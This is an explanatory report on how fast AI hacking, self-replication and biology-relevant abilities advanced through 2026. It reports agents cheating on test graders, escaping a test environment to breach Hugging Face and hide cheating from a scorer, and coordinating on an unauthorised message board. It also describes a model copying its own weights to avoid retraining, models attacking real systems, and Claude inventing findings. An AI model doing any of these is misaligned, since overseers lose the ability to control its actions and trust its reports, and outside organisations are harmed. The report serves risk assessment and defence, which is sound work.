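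Inside the networks, agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no weakness. After capturing a useful machine, they often failed to search it for information that would have led them further, which an experienced tester would do at once. A system designed for security testing failed on the same hard cases. The agents also repeatedly set off decoys meant to expose intruders. But GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program that the researchers had not included among its targets, and some agents regained access after antivirus software had removed their tools. Liu, Dai and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

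### AISI's ranges

That conclusion was about the models of spring 2026, and AISI's results over the same year show how fast models improved. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and AISI noted that capability can jump without the release of a new model. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

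AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it, so an agent has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

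Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If other runs cost about the same, an attacker could make a hundred attempts for $5,000. However, AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulated company had no security team monitoring its network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is still strong evidence of a large gain in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

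Single-task scores were a much weaker sign of this gain. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. These differences are small compared with the one on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten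 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a model able to solve Zero Energy could be available for anyone to download at some point in 2027.

The skills that ranges test are useful outside them. In a separate experiment, AISI had several models look for ways to exploit a misconfigured computing system. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

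### Weak defences and short budgets

AISI acknowledged that, as of July 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. Agents also started with network access, which a real intruder has to obtain. Zero Energy's stronger controls narrow the gap between the ranges and real networks. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks go further, with antivirus software and an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity, but AgentCyberRange leaves out attacks that rely on deceiving employees or compromising a supplier.

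The lack of defenders matters because agents have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra against fully hardened targets, although it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A perfect score on a range without defenders is therefore weak evidence that an agent could get through a network with a competent security team.

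Cheating can inflate scores too, because a grader that checks only the final answer may count a run that involved cheating as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported that each of the five leading models it had tested for hacking tried to cheat at least once in 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Agents also attacked systems that their instructions had put off limits. OpenAI disclosed that AISI identified 19 such events in a range test that began that month, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

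Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit would have stopped it well before it finished. GLM-5.1 spent an average of 111 minutes on each of AgentCyberRange's network tasks, which suggests that many of its runs reached the limit. Liu, Dai and colleagues accept that longer budgets, better tools or instructions suited to a particular model might raise the scores. Refusals also lower scores when researchers count them as failures, even though someone who removed a model's safeguards would not face that obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 network trials, which the researchers excluded from its score.

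These errors don't simply cancel out, because they matter for different kinds of attack. The missing defenders matter most when the target is one well-protected organisation. The short budgets matter more when an attacker can spend freely and doesn't care which target is breached, because that attacker can let agents run for days and abandon any network that proves hard to break into. Ranges therefore probably overstate the danger to a bank with round-the-clock monitoring and may understate the danger to thousands of small firms with none.

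### Time horizons

A range shows whether an agent can attack one particular network. To compare progress over several years, researchers use time horizons. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, the most common standard. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and *b* is 1. It would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore far from being a reliable substitute for a day of a person's work.

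Estimates of how fast horizons grow have changed a good deal. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that the horizon for software tasks was doubling about every seven months. Liu, Yu and colleagues still used that figure in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Help Net Security reports a newer METR estimate of 4.2 months, measured since late 2024. For hacking, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months.

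| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, some areas, older | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| METR, software, older | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every 4.2 months grows more than 50-fold. Even AISI's hacking estimate may now be too slow, because it predates Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Astra models.

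Time horizons have limits as a measure of danger. Given the results on freelance projects, a horizon measured on programming may not apply to other work. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, and when a model solves nearly all the tasks in a set, it is hard to tell where its limit lies. Hacking resembles programming more than most work does, so time horizons are more useful for hacking than for biology or drones.

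### An attack on HAWK

In July 2026, a model showed expert-level skill by finding an attack that human specialists had missed in two years of review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*.

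The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would divide the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The model cost almost $1,700 an hour, but it found in days what experts had missed in two years. This is good evidence of expert skill in one part of offensive work. It is weaker evidence of the ability to carry out autonomous attacks, because a researcher took part and because studying the mathematics of a signature method is very different from moving through a defended network. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no working system at risk. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they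 saw no immediate threat to the public.

### Self-replication, part by part

Self-replication matters because a company can shut down copies of an AI agent on its own servers, but not copies that have spread to other people's machines.

AISI published a benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025 to detect this ability as it emerged. It covers four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). This is a generous standard, because an agent that succeeds only once in 15 tries has about an even chance of passing if its attempts are independent.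 RepliBench also tested the parts separately, so a model could do well without ever completing the whole process.

In its Frontier AI Risk Management reports, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In the first version, from 2025, an agent ran on a cluster of computers and had to keep a service working as demand changed. Starting more copies of itself was one way to do this. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to copy themselves more, although some highly capable models stayed within their limits throughout.

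Liu, Yu and colleagues made the task harder in the February 2026 version. The agent was told to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its running instances. The process would soon remove any new instances started in the same place too, so to succeed, the agent had to set itself up separately elsewhere on the cluster. Of 21 models and settings, 18 started a new instance at least once, but only seven ever set themselves up separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs without extended thinking and 40% with it. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of runs but succeeded in only 20%.

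This test leaves out most of what makes self-replication difficult. The agent already had permission to use the cluster, so it did not have to break into a computer or pay for one, and it could reuse existing software. The instructions also gave it a legitimate reason to start more copies. The results therefore measure skill at managing servers more than a drive to survive. The models tested are also old, all from 2025 or earlier.

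### Breaking in and making a copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. They instructed an agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models and instructions.

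Models from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models copied themselves. The table shows how often the first attack in the series produced a working copy, both including and excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate in all runs |
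|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude models succeeded more often at hacking the server than at producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control about as reliably and produced a copy in 29 of 36 runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. These are ordinary technical tasks that developers train their models to do well.

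The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. They set up four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on the first. The model broke into the second server and installed itself, and the new copy did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth server after 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers stopped it there.

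One successful chain shows that the process is possible, but not that it is common. In separate tests at three successive stages, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19%, 9% and 6% of the time, without refusals. If the stages were independent and each copy had one attempt, a chain would get through all three about once in a thousand tries. A real agent could try again or attack several machines.

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down. This would take each copy more than five attempts on suitable machines at a success rate of 19%, or about 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder, so a lack of time alone might not prevent growth.

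The difficulty of finding suitable machines would probably limit self-replication, at least for now. Qwen3.5-122B has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two high-end AI chips to run, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B can run on one. Few servers on the internet have such hardware, and if only one in a thousand were suitable, each copy would need a thousand times as many attempts. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the agent a named target with the right chips. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable servers with such chips is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

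The targets were also unrealistically easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and breaking in exposed login details that real web applications rarely store where an intruder could find them. The agent also didn't have to pay for computers, because it took over machines that the researchers had supplied. An agent that rented hardware wouldn't need to break in, and the chip that runs the smaller Qwen models costs only $1 to $2 an hour, but the agent would need money and an account that the provider did not close.

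The results may also understate what current models can do. The researchers did not tune the software or train any model for the task, and most of the models they tested now have more capable successors. Many attempts failed because the model ran out of working memory or time during the transfer, not because it was unable to do the work. Nobody has published results from the same test for the Astra models, which would probably do better.

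None of these results shows that a model would replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. Researchers have provoked related behaviour under special conditions. In one study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison condition was 0.5%.

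A leading private model acting on its own would also have to steal its own weights from a well-guarded company and find hardware powerful enough to run them. A person who starts the process with an open-weight model has neither problem. Qwen's refusals were also inconsistent, so rewording the request often got around them.

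## Real intrusions carried out by AI agents

Tests on simulated networks can't settle how agents would fare against a real organisation that is trying to keep them out. Two real intrusions have unusually detailed public accounts. In 2025, people used copies of a commercial model to spy on companies and governments. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test without being told to.

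### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the following ten days, it closed the group's accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

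The group had built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details to get further into the network, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

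In these examples the operator was busy for only 3–6% of the time the agent was working, so one person could in principle have supervised about 18 to 30 intrusions at once. Anthropic estimates that people did 10–20% of the work overall, which would mean a smaller gain, with Claude multiplying what they could do by between five and ten.

The campaign also moved faster than people could have worked by hand. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, several a second. It kept track of its work over several days, so an attack could resume after a break without an operator reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

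Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar. The case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic also describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. It also doesn't show that the agent made the group more successful. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one target in six, but nobody knows how many a skilled human team would have breached.

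Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruder. It based the 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain the calculation. Such a measure may overstate the AI's share of the work, since an agent that makes thousands of routine requests appears to do nearly everything even if a person makes the few important decisions. High request rates are also normal for automated scanning tools that don't use AI. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. The percentage is one company's estimate, though the general account is plausible and later cases resemble it.

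### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. Most of these actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but the agents quickly replaced failed approaches. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level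 access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained login details for production systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services during the attack, according to OpenAI (2026).

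METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Early reports had suggested one or two. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

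OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately, but the message board let them share discoveries and continue one another's work. A weakness that one agent found was soon available to hundreds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents dividing the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some looking for login details and some coordinating the rest. They also got in each other's way. One complained that another agent's constant output was blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

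This is the best real-world evidence so far on how copies work together. It supports the argument from copying in that sharing made the group far more capable than a set of independent attempts would have been. But sharing also spread bad decisions, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating, which weakens the argument. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then argued for continuing because of its goal. Others began working for what they called the "swarm" instead of on their own tasks.

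The agents weren't trying to damage Hugging Face. OpenAI first explained that they were looking for solutions to the benchmark. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a different conclusion from METR and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI later added that its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to evade, so the intrusion did nothing for their scores.

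Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed the most reasoning were the most active. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's commercial products permit, so a criminal who obtained the same model might not be able to afford the same attack.

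The breach nevertheless answers one objection to the tests on cyber ranges, that their simulated networks had no defenders. Hugging Face had a security team and automated detection, but discovered and removed the intruders only after they had reached sensitive systems.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. The dates below come from its technical report.

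| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage caused by agents, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
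| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI therefore did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended and nine days after they entered the production systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a similar figure. The discovery was also partly luck, because the alert on 19 July came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets in that intrusion. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to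 connect its agents to the attack.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate about the alert, but readers could easily have missed that Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's description of the models changed too. At first it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the unnamed model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had deactivated. By 26 August it was describing the prototype as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and as the main driver of the intrusion. These statements can all be true, since models of similar size can differ in ability, but "pre-release" had suggested that OpenAI planned to release the model. The technical report also mentioned another internal model, from the same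 family as Astra, which took part in the separate attack on OpenAI's network.

The distinction affects how close ordinary users are to being able to carry out this kind of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale the same month, and agents running it played a smaller part. One repeated an attack that the prototype had developed and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to go further failed. A commercial model without its usual safeguards could therefore do some of the work, at least after a stronger model had developed the attack.

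### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500, had led to an intrusion.

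In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was corrected to say that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not escaped from the test.

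The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

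Anthropic later revised this account in a longer assessment, which disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic had originally described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed the internet was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers edited the record to give Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model still tended to attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In repeated runs, the research model usually continued, which suggests that its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

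Meta's disclosure in August was much shorter. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

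Irregular, which ran the tests for both Anthropic and Meta, told Reuters that the same fault caused the incidents both companies disclosed. The cases are therefore not independent evidence of how often agents attack real targets, but they do show that models from several developers will attack real systems if told to hack and given internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related incident in AISI's own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given it access.

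### Criminals and spies in 2026

Outside of tests, people used AI agents for crime and espionage against intended victims in 2026, and some of them worked very fast. Anthropic's September report on misuse described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one breach, a suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

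The same report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also used agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to modify the malware until it went undetected. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another case, in which a group that included Chinese undergraduates kept Claude searching for software flaws around the clock. In one month, one line of this work turned up more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws.

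Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. The cases alone cannot prove this, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. It is easier to establish how fast the campaigns were than how much AI added to what the same people would otherwise have achieved.

In late June, an agent also carried out much of a ransomware attack, in which an intruder encrypts a victim's data and demands payment to restore it. The security company Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and considered the attack the first documented case of its kind, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds and encrypted 1,342 configuration items, but never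 saved the decryption key. The victim therefore could not have recovered the data even by paying. A human extortionist would be unlikely to overlook this, since victims have little reason to pay a criminal known to be unable to restore their files.

People chose the victim, started the agent and supplied the servers for the attack, although headlines described it as having no human at the keyboard, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). As in the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent carried out the attack autonomously for a purpose people had set.

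### What case reports leave out

Case reports prove that agents can succeed outside simulations. They are also good evidence of how fast agents work, because computers record the time of each action. The Hugging Face agents gained wide access within 13 hours, whereas a typical organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to the figure Air and colleagues cite.

Estimating how often agents succeed would require knowing how many intrusions they attempted and how many succeeded, including undetected ones. If investigators know of ten successful intrusions, there may have been only those ten, or a thousand of which they found 1%. The reports don't show which. Anthropic also selected notable cases, which makes the reports even less suitable for estimating a rate.

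Some intrusions may go undetected. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the attacks by its models. Anthropic found the cases because it had a record of everything its models did and searched it, and it still missed one incident at first. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such record with a developer. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who used closed models or were careless.

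Most of what is known also comes from companies reporting on themselves. A developer may want to appear open or to advertise its models' capabilities, and Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign ended by recommending AI for defence. A developer may also want to limit legal trouble. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. These motives could lead companies to overstate or understate what happened, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that every account is exaggerated.

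The evidence is stronger for the Hugging Face breach than for the 2025 campaign, the other main case. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, and outside researchers read about 1,300 agent transcripts. There is no comparable account of the 2025 campaign from a victim or an outside reviewer. However, the researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach were not fully independent. OpenAI provided the transcripts and asked them to review only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

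### Whether defenders gain as much

Many people respond to such cases by pointing out that defenders can use the same AI. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the breach, and its AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take people days.

But the company had trouble finding a model that would help. The commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. The attacking agents, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but did not conclude that developers should remove safeguards. Developers can also give verified defenders fuller access, as OpenAI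 did for Hugging Face afterwards.

Repairing software gives defenders a more lasting advantage. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but a defender who finds one first can remove it for everyone who installs the repair. While reviewing the July breach, OpenAI found that its models had identified more flaws in a program the agents had exploited, and OpenAI reported them to the program's maker.

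AI can also help prove that a program lacks certain flaws, by writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Such proofs used to take experts years, and those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A proof is a particularly good defence against large numbers of copies. If each attempt to break a program has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If a proof rules out the flaw the copies are looking for, the chance is zero regardless of the number of attempts.

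The protection extends only to what the proof covers. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't prevent an employee from choosing a weak password or leaving login details where others can find them. Login details played a part in the Hugging Face breach, in two of the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed and in the thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, so better code would have stopped only some of these attacks.

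Security patches also have to be installed. Some hospital equipment depends on software that only the manufacturer may change, and utilities often have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating the systems that control their plants. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited.

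AI could make this delay more dangerous even if it speeds up the technical work equally for both sides. Suppose a hospital installs a repair 60 days after its release, and attackers need 30 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 59 days, even if AI also helped the manufacturer write the repair faster. The hospital would have to install repairs within 31 days to be as safe as before.

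Attackers face fewer delays of this kind. A new detection method used to slow them down because they had to rebuild their tools by hand. In the Russian operation, agents did the rebuilding, and Anthropic thinks that capable attackers could in theory now get around detection faster than defenders can improve it. Automated defence can also be quick, but it may still come too late. The public software repository that Mythos 5 used removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

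Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the defender. A large cloud company that controls its own servers can use AI to find a flaw, test a repair and install it everywhere within days. AI may well help such a company more than its attackers, especially if the company has access to better models than they do. A small hospital has old equipment and few security staff, and depends on other companies for repairs. It benefits from the half-year or so before open-weight models catch up only if the repairs arrive and it can install them in that time.

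## Tests of biological knowledge and planning on paper

Researchers can't safely let an AI agent attempt a biological attack, so most tests of what AI could contribute to one take place on paper. In some, a model answers a fixed set of questions by itself, and researchers compare its score with human specialists' scores. In others, people answer questions or write plans, some with AI and some with only the internet, and graders compare the results.

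A question set is cheap to run, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. It measures what a model knows, but not how much of that knowledge a user would be able to get from it and apply. Trials with people measure uplift directly, but they take months and usually involve few participants.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Its 322 questions are about practical work in a virology laboratory, and many concern experiments that have gone wrong. The test covers methods that are useful in medicine but open to misuse, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considered it much more informative than other public tests because it was designed to test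 tacit knowledge with questions whose answers are not on the internet.

Each question on the test comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the test. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own speciality, which is low but well above chance.

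Leading models now score more than twice as high.

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own speciality | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |

The GPT scores come from SecureBio and the Claude scores from Anthropic, so small differences between them mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

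According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the experts' average to well above it within a year. Its progress has since slowed. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same in September. The models may lack some of the knowledge the test requires, or some of the remaining questions may have debatable answers.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model scored 52% on the questions without images, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, the model scored 61% and experts scored 31%.

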